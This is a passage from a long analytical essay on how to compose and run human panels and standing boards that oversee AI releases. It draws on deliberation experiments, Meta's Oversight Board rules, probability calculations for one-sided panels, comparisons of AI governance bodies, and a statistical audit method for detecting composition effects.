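Goyal and colleagues measured the spread of opinion by its variance. In the control group, which only answered the surveys, variance fell slightly on nearly every question, so thinking about a subject twice seems to bring people a little closer together. Deliberation had less uniform effects. It widened disagreement on 28 of the metaverse questions and narrowed it on 43. On generative AI, it narrowed disagreement on 40 of 44 questions, with a typical reduction of 9.3%, compared with 5.8% for the control group.

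The last two rows instead show whether the same people end up at the same end of the scale. Suppose everyone moves halfway toward the average. The spread shrinks, but the person most in favor of a proposal is still the most in favor. If many supporters and doubters switch sides, the spread may not change at all.

Goyal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of people in their first and second answers. Tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, so (1 + tau)/2 is the share that keep it. On a typical generative AI question, about 66% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 69% in the control group, which answered twice without deliberating. Deliberation therefore reordered about 3 more pairs in every 100.

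The difference is small but consistent. Tau was lower after deliberation on 41 of the 44 generative AI questions and 69 of the 71 metaverse questions. Goyal and colleagues take reordering as a sign that people reconsidered their positions instead of just drifting with the group. That is plausible, but a confusing briefing would also reorder people by making their second answers more random.

The controls received no briefing and heard no experts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of discussion from the effects of the briefing and the experts. This matters to an organizer because a written brief is much cheaper than a meeting. People were also assigned to rooms at random, which mixed those with different views, and the researchers left out questions about identity. The forums are therefore evidence that a well-run discussion among strangers with mixed views is fairly safe, but they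 provide no evidence about one-sided panels.

To study what people said in discussion, Goyal and colleagues analyzed a 2021 event called Shaping Our Future, in which 617 people from 38 US colleges and other post-secondary institutions discussed political and economic reforms in 116 groups. A language model scored each of 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). In groups whose average score was one point higher, opinion moved about 1.6 points further toward the proposal on a 10-point scale. People who said nothing on the topic also moved, by about 1.2 points.

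The association was stronger where speakers justified their positions, but not where they raised new points. The 1.6 rose to about 2.1 if the average justification score in a room was one point higher on a five-point scale. The researchers conclude that people selectively take up well-reasoned arguments. But they scored justification only by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes" to support the speaker's point, and a vivid anecdote can be a poor argument. The study is also observational. People already persuaded by the briefing would speak in favor of a proposal and report a changed opinion even if the conversation had no effect on anyone.

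### Partisans who became more accurate

Some one-sided groups improve when their members influence one another. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) describes an experiment by Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola on all-Republican and all-Democratic groups. Participants answered politically charged factual questions, such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama. They then saw other members' answers and could revise their own.

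Individuals' answers became 35% more accurate. They also became more similar to the other party's answers, although the parties never exchanged information. According to *Empirica*, a paper about the software the team used, journal reviewers doubted that the setting was political enough to bring out partisan bias. The team reran the experiment with a more politicized screen design, and the result held.

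This result seems to contradict the Colorado experiment, but the tasks were very different. Here the questions had correct answers, and participants had a reason to get them right. They also exchanged numbers, so nobody could win others over with a moving speech. Becker cautioned that a group trying to stir up controversy might behave differently. The experiment is much more relevant to a panel that estimates how often a medical answer is wrong than to one that decides whether a joke is acceptable.

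Even for factual questions, an organizer may gain less than the 35% suggests. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and three people guess 6, 10 and 20. They are off by 4.7 on average. If they see one another's guesses and all move to the average, 12, each is off by only 2. But the organizer could have averaged the original guesses without sharing them. Sharing answers helps a panel only as much as it improves the combined answer.

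Whether social influence makes a group's estimate more accurate depends on the group. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that the effect of influence depends on how concentrated it is in a few members and on how the original guesses are distributed. If four people guess 8, 10, 12 and 500 and the true answer is about 10, following any of the first three is better than using the average of 132.5. If the guesses are balanced around the truth, following one prominent member ignores what the others know. Since an organizer rarely knows in advance which situation applies, it is safer not to show everyone the chair's estimate first.

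Knowing one another's politics can also lead members to defer to the wrong people. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) found in experiments that people thought those who shared their politics were better at an unrelated task, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate. There is therefore little reason to tell members one another's politics unless they need to know.

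### Reconvened juries

A company may also want discussion so that juries treat similar cases alike. But if the first person to speak sways the second, and the two of them sway the third, a jury's verdict may depend on who happened to speak first. The same jury could then reach opposite verdicts on two nearly identical cases.

This is hard to test with the same people, because they remember what they decided together last time. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, solved the problem by changing the pseudonyms members saw. People who had already deliberated together thought they were meeting a new group, so the researchers could give the same jury a second, similar case.

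The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because of polarization, as initial majorities grew into consensus. When the researchers combined members' views without deliberation, the results were less consistent. Hu and colleagues concluded, as quoted on JD Supra, that society's trust in groups is well founded "but only when they deliberate".

That goes too far, because a jury can be consistent by making the same mistake every time. Consistency is valuable when raters extend a developer's own policy to new cases, since users can fairly complain if similar requests get different treatment. It is less valuable when a panel is looking for harms that others have missed, because a majority whose views harden during discussion may persuade the one person who noticed a harm to change their mind.

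### Two months of argument about AI risk

In all of these experiments, people talked for a few hours at most, and few were experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a far more intensive attempt to get informed people to agree. In a forecasting tournament the institute held in 2022, specialists and generalist forecasters disagreed greatly about threats to humanity. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular.

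The worried specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 was 20%. The skeptics, mostly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for "cruxes", questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. Neither side moved substantially toward the other. One of the best cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

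*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, interprets the project as evidence that the two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, rather than simply having different values. If so, their failure to converge is more sobering, because discussion is supposed to resolve factual disagreements. But the decisive facts concerned what AI would do by 2100, so no one in these debates could look them up as a judge can look up a precedent that colleagues have overlooked.

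The result suggests that a board split over how dangerous AI is in general will stay split however well it runs its meetings. It doesn't show that board members will never change their minds, because the institute chose people who disagreed, many of them had probably heard the main arguments before, and unlike appeals judges, they didn't have to reach a joint verdict. A board split in this way would do better to discuss what would have to be true for a particular release to be unsafe, and whether anyone can find that out before the release date.

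### A procedure for panels that discuss

Some panels shouldn't discuss before they judge. If raters are there to show how the public reacts to a response on first reading, a briefing and a debate will make them unusually well informed, and their later opinions will no longer reflect that first reaction. Discussion is most useful when members may know different facts or when the panel has to apply a written rule to an awkward case.

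Organizers can also save money by reserving discussion for items that divide the panel. If three members judge independently and each has a 95% chance of flagging an item, they will disagree about 14% of the time, so most clear cases won't need a meeting. With a 60% chance each, they will disagree 72% of the time. But a one-sided panel may agree because its members share a blind spot, so the organizer should send a random sample of unanimous items to a differently composed panel.

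For items that do go to discussion, the evidence supports the following steps.

Before any discussion, each member votes privately and writes down a short reason. This keeps the first speaker or the most senior member from setting the answer for everyone. It also preserves observations that a member might hesitate to raise once a majority has formed, and the moderator can read the reasons aloud without names.

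**A balanced brief.** Members then read a page or two with the best arguments on each side and any facts that experts have supplied. The brief guards against members hearing only one side, so it matters most on panels where nobody would otherwise make the opposing case. People from each side can judge its fairness better than the organizer can, by checking whether it includes the arguments they would have made. Members read the brief after the first vote so that any mistakes in it don't affect every recorded judgment.

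**Moderated turns.** A speaking queue and a time limit, like the 45 seconds in Meta's forums, stop confident people from taking over. The moderator should give early turns to members whose first vote was in the minority and ask everyone for something the others can check, since an anecdote may be persuasive but contain little information. To avoid steering the panel, the moderator should not know which verdict the organizer prefers. Online panels can use pseudonyms and hide members' politics and job titles.

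**A private second vote.** Members vote again in private before anyone announces a group position. Privacy makes members less likely to give in just to avoid friction or look good, and it lets someone who was silent in the meeting record their disagreement. The vote can't undo a biased discussion, as the anonymous answers in Colorado showed, so it can't replace the brief.

**A record of votes before and after discussion.** Suppose a panel of six first votes four to two for "unsafe", then votes unanimously for "unsafe" after discussion. Someone who sees only the final vote will think the case was easy, even though the panel was divided at first. The two who changed their votes may have learned a fact or may have grown tired of arguing, and their written reasons can help to show which. Comparing the two votes across many cases will also show whether discussion consistently makes panels stricter,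 as it led mock juries to make a company pay more.

If members vote both before and after discussion, the organizer should announce in advance which vote decides the outcome. The second vote is the natural choice if the panel's job is to reach a considered judgment, and the first if its job is to report what people like its members think. If the organizer waits until both results are in, they could pick the more convenient verdict.

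## Assembling a standing AI oversight board

A standing board keeps the same members for years, so besides setting a procedure for meetings, its organizer has to decide who chooses the members, which of them hear each case and what they can be removed for. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier treat membership as one of five main design choices, alongside responsibilities, legal structure, decision-making and resources. These choices affect one another. A careful mix of members achieves little if the small panels that hear cases leave out part of it, or if the company can replace any member it dislikes.

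Meta's Oversight Board publishes its rules in more detail than comparable bodies do, so it is the best place to see how these choices work in practice. Its cases concern social media posts and are usually simpler than decisions about AI models, but an AI board would have to fill its seats and panels in much the same way.

### How the Board fills a panel

The Oversight Board's June 2025 bylaws require members from seven regions: the United States and Canada, Latin America and the Caribbean, Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, Central and South Asia, and Asia Pacific and Oceania. If a region loses its last member, the Board can keep working but has six months to fill the gap.

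A standard case goes to five members drawn at random, including at least one from the region the post mainly affects. The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) also requires gender diversity on case panels but doesn't give a number. Its requirements are stricter for policy opinions, in which the Board advises Meta on a general rule. Those panels also usually have five members, with no more than two from one region and no more than three of one gender.

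All five panelists must take part, and nobody may abstain. They aim for consensus but can decide by majority, and the published decision includes any dissenting views. The Board withholds the panelists' names for their safety, which also prevents outsiders from measuring how members influence one another.

The whole Board then reviews the draft. Any member can comment, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. An outnumbered panelist can therefore alert the rest of the Board, as the whistleblower explanation of judges' behavior requires. Two kinds of case skip the full-board vote. Summary decisions cover posts on which Meta has already reversed itself, so it matters little who hears them. Expedited cases, which the Board must finish within 30 days, have urgent consequences, yet the panel alone makes the final decision.

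Facebook (now Meta) originally aimed for an Oversight Board that was diverse in political outlook as well as region, gender and religion (Harris, *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process*, 2019). The Board now describes its 20 members as coming from a variety of political backgrounds. But the rules for assigning cases don't mention political outlook, so a panel's political mix depends on which members are drawn.

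It is understandable that panels are balanced by region but not by politics. A member's region is easy to establish, but political labels are hard to compare across countries, and a Brazilian conservative and a Canadian one may disagree about most cases. As a result, someone from sub-Saharan Africa will always review a post from Kenya, but a post that divides left and right may be reviewed by five people from the same side.

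### The odds of a one-sided draw

Suppose 6 of the 20 members hold a minority outlook. It could be political, or it could be a view about AI, such as that companies release models too quickly. A panel contains none of the six if every seat goes to one of the other 14 members. The chance of this depends on the number of seats:

- Three seats: 14/20 × 13/19 × 12/18 = 32%
- Five seats: 14/20 × 13/19 × 12/18 × 11/17 × 10/16 = 13%
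- Seven seats: the five-seat figure × 9/15 × 8/14 = 4%

Enlarging the board doesn't stop small panels from missing a minority outlook. Facebook planned to appoint 40 members to its board. If 12 of them had held a minority outlook, a random panel of five would have included none of the 12 about 15% of the time.

The risk of a one-sided panel depends on who fills the regional seat. If that member holds the majority outlook, there is an 18% chance that the other four members do too, but a regional member with the minority outlook rules out a panel made up entirely of the majority. Cases from a region whose members all hold the majority outlook will therefore get one-sided panels more often than cases from a region whose members differ.

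Random draws can also over-represent the six members. They hold at least three of the five seats on 13% of panels, about as often as they hold none. With that majority, they can decide the case even though only 30% of the board shares their outlook.

The appeals courts give a rough idea of how many verdicts this could change. Yoshino and Lemos report that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions. If panels of five had decided 200 cases with the same 6-to-14 split throughout, about 26 of the panels would have had no minority member. On the appeals courts, replacing one judge on a one-sided panel with an appointee of the other party moved results by 5 to 11 percentage points in controversial areas of law. At that rate, a minority member would have changed one to three of the 26 verdicts.

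That is a small number for six years of work, but one verdict can settle many disputes. The Board chooses cases partly for their value as precedents, and Meta checks whether it can apply each ruling to identical posts in a similar context. Each draw would matter even more for an AI board that decides whether a company may release a model.

### Reserved seats, larger panels and full-board review

An organizer can reserve a seat for the minority outlook or make the panels larger. A lighter form of reservation is to draw five members at random and, if none has the minority outlook, replace one with a randomly chosen member who does. The table compares these options for the same board, ignoring the rules on region and gender.

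| Way of filling the panel | No minority member | Exactly one | Minority members hold most seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random seats | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| Five random seats | 13% | 39% | 13% |
| Seven random seats | 4% | 23% | 8% |
| Five seats, one reserved and four random | 0% | 26% | 27% |
| Five random seats, with a swap if needed | 0% | 52% | 13% |

A reserved seat guarantees the minority a voice but overcorrects, because minority members can be drawn for the random seats too. They end up with a majority on 27% of panels, twice as often as without the reserved seat. Each of the six would also hear about 34% of cases, compared with 21% for each of the other 14 members. The swap solves the same problem with much less distortion, since each minority member would hear about 27% of cases and each other member 24%.

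Either kind of reservation requires someone to decide who belongs to the minority. Members may dislike the label, and a member who sits as "the skeptic" may feel bound to be skeptical. The main advantage of larger panels is that they need no labels. Moving from five seats to seven takes 40% more of the members' time per case but raises the chance of having at least two minority members from 48% to 72%.

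If the organizer does use labels, past votes are better than party membership because, as Fischman argues about judges, colleagues respond to how a member votes. New members have no record, but they could privately judge a set of old cases before joining. The company should never see those answers, because it could use them to screen out strict candidates.

Full-board review can correct a panel whose majority disagrees with most of the board, such as the 13% of panels on which minority members hold most of the seats. It does less for the minority, whose six members would need five allies to reach the 11 votes required to send a case back if all 20 members vote. Even then, the new panel would have the same 13% chance of including no minority members.

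The right to comment may be more useful to them than the vote. A member who knows a fact that the panel missed can supply it without first persuading 10 others. But comments arrive after five people have agreed on a text, when changing course takes more work than it would have during the discussion. Earlier in the process, the rulebook lets a majority of the panel ask for advice from a member who isn't on it, or ask the whole Board to discuss the case. A one-sided panel is the least likely to notice that it needs either, so it would be better to let any two members of the board demand a full discussion.

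The simplest option for an AI board with only a handful of cases a year is for all seven or nine members to hear every case, instead of dividing into panels. The organizer then has to get the mix of members right only once, at appointment. But a bad mix would affect every ruling, so the board needs a deadline for filling gaps, like the six months the Oversight Board allows when a region is unrepresented.

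### Who chooses the members

Capture is the risk that a board comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. It can happen without bribery, because a company can get much the same result by choosing agreeable people at the start.

Facebook chose the Board's first co-chairs and worked with them to choose the rest. The company excluded current and former employees and their partners, major shareholders, serving government officials and senior party figures. Harris wrote that the company wanted people experienced at deliberating "collegially as open-minded contributors on a team." On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Yoshino, a law professor who joined the Board, recalled what felt like 12 layers of interviews (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). Collegial people are easier to work with, but a board selected for collegiality will probably dissent less, and outsiders could easily mistake that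 for agreement on the merits.

The Board now largely chooses its own new members. A committee of members proposes candidates, and each candidate needs a majority vote of the Board. A group of managers then formally appoints those who are approved. Members serve three-year terms for up to nine years in total, and the managers can remove them only for breaking the code of conduct, not for how they rule on content.

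Meta still has some indirect control. It selects the trustees who oversee the Board's money, and the individual trustees also serve as the managers who appoint members. Meta pays for at least six years in advance and can't take the money back, so it can't punish a ruling by withdrawing funds. But it reads the trust's reports before deciding how much to give next. Meta also controls some of what panels see. It can decline some requests for information, and its lawyers can remove ineligible cases from the shortlist, so even a perfectly balanced panel never gets to review those cases.

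Meta has some control even over the rules on panels. To require political balance in that part of the bylaws, the Board would need a two-thirds vote and the consent of both the managers and Meta, neither of whom may withhold it unreasonably. It may be easier to use the rulebook, which the Board's own members wrote. The Board put its gender rule there and could presumably add one on political outlook.

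Self-renewal protects a board from the company, but it also lets a majority gradually replace the minority. In the 14-to-6 example, the majority has more than the 11 votes needed to approve a candidate. If it always chose people who shared its outlook, it would eventually replace all six minority members as they reached the nine-year limit, without breaking any rules. The managers must preserve the balance of regions when they appoint people, but the bylaws don't require them to preserve the balance of political outlooks.

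### How other bodies choose

Bodies that oversee or advise on AI have tried several other arrangements.

| Body | Who chooses the members | What the rules balance or require |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | The Secretary-General proposes 40 experts after an open call; the General Assembly appoints them | Expertise, region and gender; no more than two people from one country or institution |
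| EU scientific panel under the AI Act | The European Commission | Expertise, independence from AI providers, and fair representation by gender and geography |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | No financial stake in the company |
| Google's 2019 advisory council | Google | No published quotas |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and does not rule on companies' decisions. Governments have the final say on its membership, so no AI company can appoint or dismiss members, but questions about its independence remain. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

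A cap on nationality can't prevent members from depending on the same funder, because 40 people from 40 countries could all rely on grants from one foundation. A tie to a funder does not prove bias, and excluding everyone with such ties might leave too few specialists, since the same donors may support much of the field. A more practical rule would be to publish each member's funding for the past few years and cap the number who share a major funder, as the UN caps the number who share an employer.

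The EU's panel advises the officials who enforce the AI Act on general-purpose models and can alert them to a model that poses serious risks. The Act requires the panel's experts to be independent of any AI provider and to publish a declaration of interests. Read narrowly, the independence requirement has the same gap, because a foundation that funds both a researcher and an AI company isn't itself a provider. The Commission selects the experts on its own, which protects the panel from companies but gives the Commission a good deal of influence over which scientific opinions it hears. Like the UN, the EU has no rule about members' political outlook or how dangerous they think AI is.

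#### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trust appoints directors, who run the company, rather than reviewing individual decisions itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a special class of shares gives the trustees this power, which began with one of five directors and grew in stages. Trust-appointed directors now hold a majority of Anthropic's board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the structure provides for five trustees, who can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

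Who the trustees are therefore matters a great deal. If they decide by majority, three of the five can choose most of the company's board, and replacing one trustee could reverse a three-to-two split. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety and national security among the trustees' fields, but expertise in a field is a poor guide to how someone would weigh safety against commercial pressure.

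Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five individuals was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

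Critics have also questioned how much power the trust has. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic has since disclosed more about the arrangement in its 2026 prospectus, and Stokel-Walker describes the arrangement as very hard to change. It is still unclear who would have the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

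Under an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, worries that the prospect of profits will sway them. OpenAI has partly separated the roles. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

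#### Google's council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council is a clear case of a dispute over membership ending a board. Google announced its eight members in March 2019, including Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Thousands of employees signed a petition to remove her because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

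Some people concluded that a technology company can't include conservatives on a board without a revolt. The petitioners objected more narrowly to what James had said about people whom AI systems might harm. One case can't show which interpretation is right. But Google had made its position harder to defend by naming members before publishing any rule for choosing them. It could not point to an agreed standard that James met, and the public couldn't tell whether Google had chosen her for her expertise or to placate critics on the right.

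The council also had no protection from the company that created it, which dissolved it in response to employees and could have done the same after an unwelcome ruling. Companies can also bypass a board. In 2022, Axon, which makes Tasers, did not consult its AI ethics board about announcing a plan to put Tasers on drones for use in schools. Nine of the 11 members resigned, a form of protest that attracts attention but that a board can use only once.

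### What Oversight Board members propose for AI companies

Several members of Meta's Oversight Board think AI companies should learn from its example. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, and Suzanne Nossel drew lessons for these companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (2025), and Nossel returned to the subject in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026). The Board itself followed with an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance (2026), the letter calls for oversight bodies that have diverse members, are independent of the companies they oversee, and do not work in isolation.

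Yoshino and Lemos make the most specific proposal. They want board members to serve fixed, staggered terms and to be removable only for cause. They also want the company to fund the board irrevocably, and the members to come from around the world and control who joins them. They find that Anthropic's trust falls short of these standards because its trustees serve one-year terms and its governing agreement was not public when they wrote. Short terms give whoever controls renewals frequent chances to drop an awkward trustee.

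All these authors have an interest in the matter because they are recommending something close to their own institution, and Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, reported that the Board was trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. Their interest is no reason to dismiss fixed terms or irrevocable funding, which would plainly make it harder for a company to punish members. Letting a board control its own membership deserves more suspicion, because it benefits sitting members and lets a majority choose like-minded successors. Yoshino and Lemos also define representation by geography and culture but do not mention political outlook, so a board built to their plan could have the same gap as their own.

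Other critics doubt that Meta's Oversight Board is worth copying. In 2020, Accountable Tech's *Advocacy groups release open letter* called the Board "toothless" and accused it of giving Facebook false legitimacy. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* describes a later letter in which a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and other groups called on the members to resign together after Meta changed its fact-checking and moderation policies without consulting the Board.

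Yoshino says he had the same worry before he joined and did not want to be a "heat shield" for Meta. He answers that Meta has obeyed every binding decision, including an order to take down a speech by Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, even though complying risked getting Facebook banned from the country. By the Board's count, Meta has also fully or partly adopted about 75% of its recommendations. That figure is weak evidence of how much Meta gave up, because recommendations vary in importance and a company will readily accept advice it already agrees with.

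Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who studied the Board's creation from inside Facebook, gave a more favorable account than the letters. She told Yoshino that many outside groups, and some senior Meta staff who had once opposed the Board, had come to like it. The staff's praise is ambiguous evidence, since they might value the Board because it improves Meta's policies or because it demands little of them.

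Yoshino believes the Board's recommendations have had more effect than its binding rulings, because many of the rulings corrected obvious mistakes. If so, the mix of members may matter most for the recommendations, where the Board has the least formal power. Almost any five people would overturn an obvious mistake, but they might disagree about which policy should replace the one that caused it. The rulebook's stricter caps for policy opinions therefore make sense, and balancing members' political outlooks would be most useful for those opinions.

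Frazier, who also co-hosts the podcast, raised the different objection that a board can learn to judge posts, but few people have the knowledge and time to judge whether a company should develop a particular AI agent. More diversity among generalists doesn't solve this. A board also can't have a seat for every combination of relevant traits, because seven regions, two outlooks and three fields of expertise make 42 combinations, more than twice the number of seats on Meta's board. An AI board would do better to reserve its seats for people who can weigh competing values and get technical facts from nonvoting outside experts.

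Klonick doubted companies would agree to any of this. She said other platforms had considered creating boards but decided their reputations weren't suffering enough to require one. Yoshino also expects AI companies to wait for a crisis. A company that waits will choose its members in a hurry and under pressure to appoint reassuring names. It therefore has good reason to publish its selection rules now, even if it doesn't appoint anyone yet.

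Some proposals avoid relying on a single board. An essay in Just Security concedes that the Oversight Board's origin in the company is a flaw and calls for several layers of oversight, including watchdogs and "user councils." The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to give several independent organizations access to their systems and to let them publicize where their conclusions differ. Separate organizations are less likely than members of one board to persuade one another to agree, though they can still share funders and blind spots.

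AI companies seem to prefer a body run by their own industry. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, described reported plans for one modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA's bylaws require more governors from the public than from the industry. An AI version would need at least that rule and a definition of "the public" that excludes people who expect to work for an AI company within a year.

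### Token members and traded seats

A board can meet every quota and still ignore the members it recruited to do so. A lone member can still have influence, as the discrimination cases showed for women on appeals panels, but the grant-review experiment suggests that being one of very few can make a person easier to sway.

The opposite problem is that colleagues may defer to the panelist from Central and South Asia as if that panelist spoke for the whole region, even though the panelist may know a lot about Pakistan and very little about Kazakhstan. The Board reduces this risk by letting panels consult outside linguists and researchers. It also rotates the role of presiding panelist, who leads the discussion and must give everyone an equal chance to speak. An organizer can check for tokenism by looking at who presides, who drafts decisions and whose objections lead to changes in the text.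 If minority members take part in every case but never write the opinion, adding a second minority seat may help more than issuing another statement about inclusion.

Reserved seats also tempt each camp's leaders to fill them with loyal people. The easiest way to get a loyal candidate past the other camp is to accept one of theirs in return. The board then looks balanced, but its members have little freedom to change their minds.

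Suppose a board has six members, three from a cautious camp and three from another, and needs four votes to block a release. If the members are moderates, each cautious member votes to block with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.4, and the board ties about 32% of the time. If the camps trade seats and fill them with loyalists, who vote to block with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, ties rise to 75%. The US Federal Election Commission has a similar design, with six seats, no more than three of them for one party, and four votes needed for major decisions. It has often deadlocked over contested cases. When an AI board ties, the company presumably proceeds as planned, so trading seats can leave the company as free as a captured board would.

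An odd number of seats prevents ties when everyone votes, but the camps will fight over the last seat. Another option is to require broader support for every candidate. On the 20-member board with a 14-to-6 split, a two-thirds rule changes nothing, because the majority already has the 14 votes needed. A three-quarters rule requires 15, so each candidate needs at least one supporter from the minority. The minority could abuse this veto by blocking everyone until it gets a loyalist of its own, which would lead to the same trade.

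A lottery is harder to bargain over. Landemore (2026) proposes in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a citizens' assembly decide the pace of AI. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and governments. A full assembly is probably too large and slow to review individual releases, but a small board could also be chosen by lottery. An outside body would list qualified people, each camp would strike a limited number it could not accept, and the organizer would draw members from the remaining names, with quotas for region and outlook. Neither camp could promise the other a particular person, and members would not owe their seats to anyone.

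## Testing whether composition is changing the judgments

An organizer can test whether a panel's make-up affects its verdicts with a small experiment, deciding who sits together and recording every vote before and after the members hear from each other. Comparing the past verdicts of different panels won't settle the question, because the panels judged different items and a verdict may not show how members influenced one another.

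### Running the audit

The organizer first chooses the difference to test, such as politics or caution about risk, and records each member's type before anyone votes. The organizer then chooses which mixes to compare, for instance five cautious members against four cautious members and one permissive one, and fills the seats by lottery within each type. Fixing the mixes in advance is more efficient than drawing everyone at random, because random draws would produce few one-sided panels. On a board of 20 with six minority members, only 13% of random panels of five would have no minority member.

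A random sample of the ordinary workload goes to two panels of different make-up in the same week. On a board, the organizer has to announce beforehand which panel's verdict will count. Some items should also go to two panels of the same make-up, because panels disagree by chance too. If each member has a 60% chance of flagging an item, two panels of three will reach opposite majority verdicts 46% of the time even though their members are alike. Differently composed panels show a composition effect only if they disagree more often than panels of the same make-up do.

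Members record a private first vote before they learn who their colleagues are. Raters who work alone stop there. Board members then discuss the item and vote privately again.

The gap between the two panels' first votes gives the headcount effect. The organizer finds the panel effect by comparing how far members of the same type moved between their first and final votes on each kind of panel. A one-sided panel whose members moved further in their original direction may have polarized, though a briefing could have caused the same shift. Giving a few extra people the briefing without the discussion would help separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion.

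### Checking the draw

Dropouts and replacements after the draw can bias a lottery. The Oversight Board assigns standard cases at random only "subject to availability and eligibility", and it may replace a panelist who can't attend. If cautious members turn down distressing cases more often, those cases will end up with more permissive panels. The organizer should therefore record the original draw and analyze the panels as drawn, regardless of who eventually sat. Chilton and Levy found that even the appeals courts depart somewhat from random assignment.

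Checking whether a draw was random by correlating members' types with their colleagues' types gives a biased result, as Jochmans (2021) shows in *Testing Random Assignment To Peer Groups*. On the 20-member board, a minority member has 5 minority members among 19 potential colleagues, while a majority member has 6. A fair lottery therefore produces a slight negative correlation. If each person in a pool of *n* has *m* colleagues, regressing a member's type on the colleagues' average type gives a coefficient of about −*m*/(*n* − *m*). For panels of five, that is −4/16, or −0.25, so an organizer who expected zero would wrongly conclude that someone had been separating like-minded members.

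Jochmans provides a corrected test and a command for running it in the statistics program Stata. An organizer who knows exactly how the lottery worked can also simulate it a few thousand times and see whether the real panels look unusual by comparison.

The first votes provide another check because members cast them before hearing from their colleagues or learning who they are. If the mix of colleagues still predicts these votes, something is wrong with the draw or the secrecy, and the organizer should fix it before interpreting the final votes.

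### Separating a member's own type from the colleagues' mix

A regression can combine the results from many panels. Basse, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Peer Effects in Group Formation Experiments*, discuss a form that suits this purpose:

vote = α + β × own type + τ × colleagues' mix + γ × own type × colleagues' mix + error

Suppose the vote is 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", own type is 1 for a cautious member and 0 for a permissive one, and the mix is the number of cautious colleagues. Then α is the chance that a permissive member with no cautious colleagues votes "unsafe". The coefficient β is how much higher that chance is for a cautious member with no cautious colleagues, and it produces the headcount effect. Each additional cautious colleague raises a permissive member's chance by τ and a cautious member's by τ + γ. If τ and γ are both zero, there is no panel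 effect of this kind.

Sunstein and his coauthors' figures for appeals judges show what the results might look like. With liberal votes as the outcome and Democratic appointees as type 1, fitting a straight line to each party's three percentages gives α = 0.29, β = 0.15, τ = 0.07 and γ = 0.02. Each Democratic colleague adds about 7 points to a Republican appointee's rate of liberal votes and about 9 points to a Democratic appointee's.

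Five votes on one item are not independent evidence, so researchers usually cluster votes by group when they calculate margins of error. Basse and colleagues cite an argument that this is too cautious for randomly formed groups. But their framework assumes that a group affects its members only through the other members' types. That assumption fails when panels judge different items, because the item also affects every member's vote, so clustering is safer in that case. If two panels judge the same item, their votes belong in one cluster.

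Basse et al. offer a permutation test for small audits in which every panel judges the same items. The organizer shuffles each member's mix of colleagues among members of the same type, recalculates the coefficient each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the real one. The shuffling stays within types because shuffling among all members could give a cautious member a set of colleagues that only a permissive member could have had.

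The regression needs panels with different mixes. If every panel has three cautious and two permissive members, each cautious member has two cautious colleagues and each permissive member has three. A member's own type then determines the mix of their colleagues, so no amount of data can separate the effects of the two. A board that balances every panel in the same way therefore can't learn from its ordinary cases how that balance affects its judgments. It would need a few differently composed shadow panels, whose verdicts don't count.

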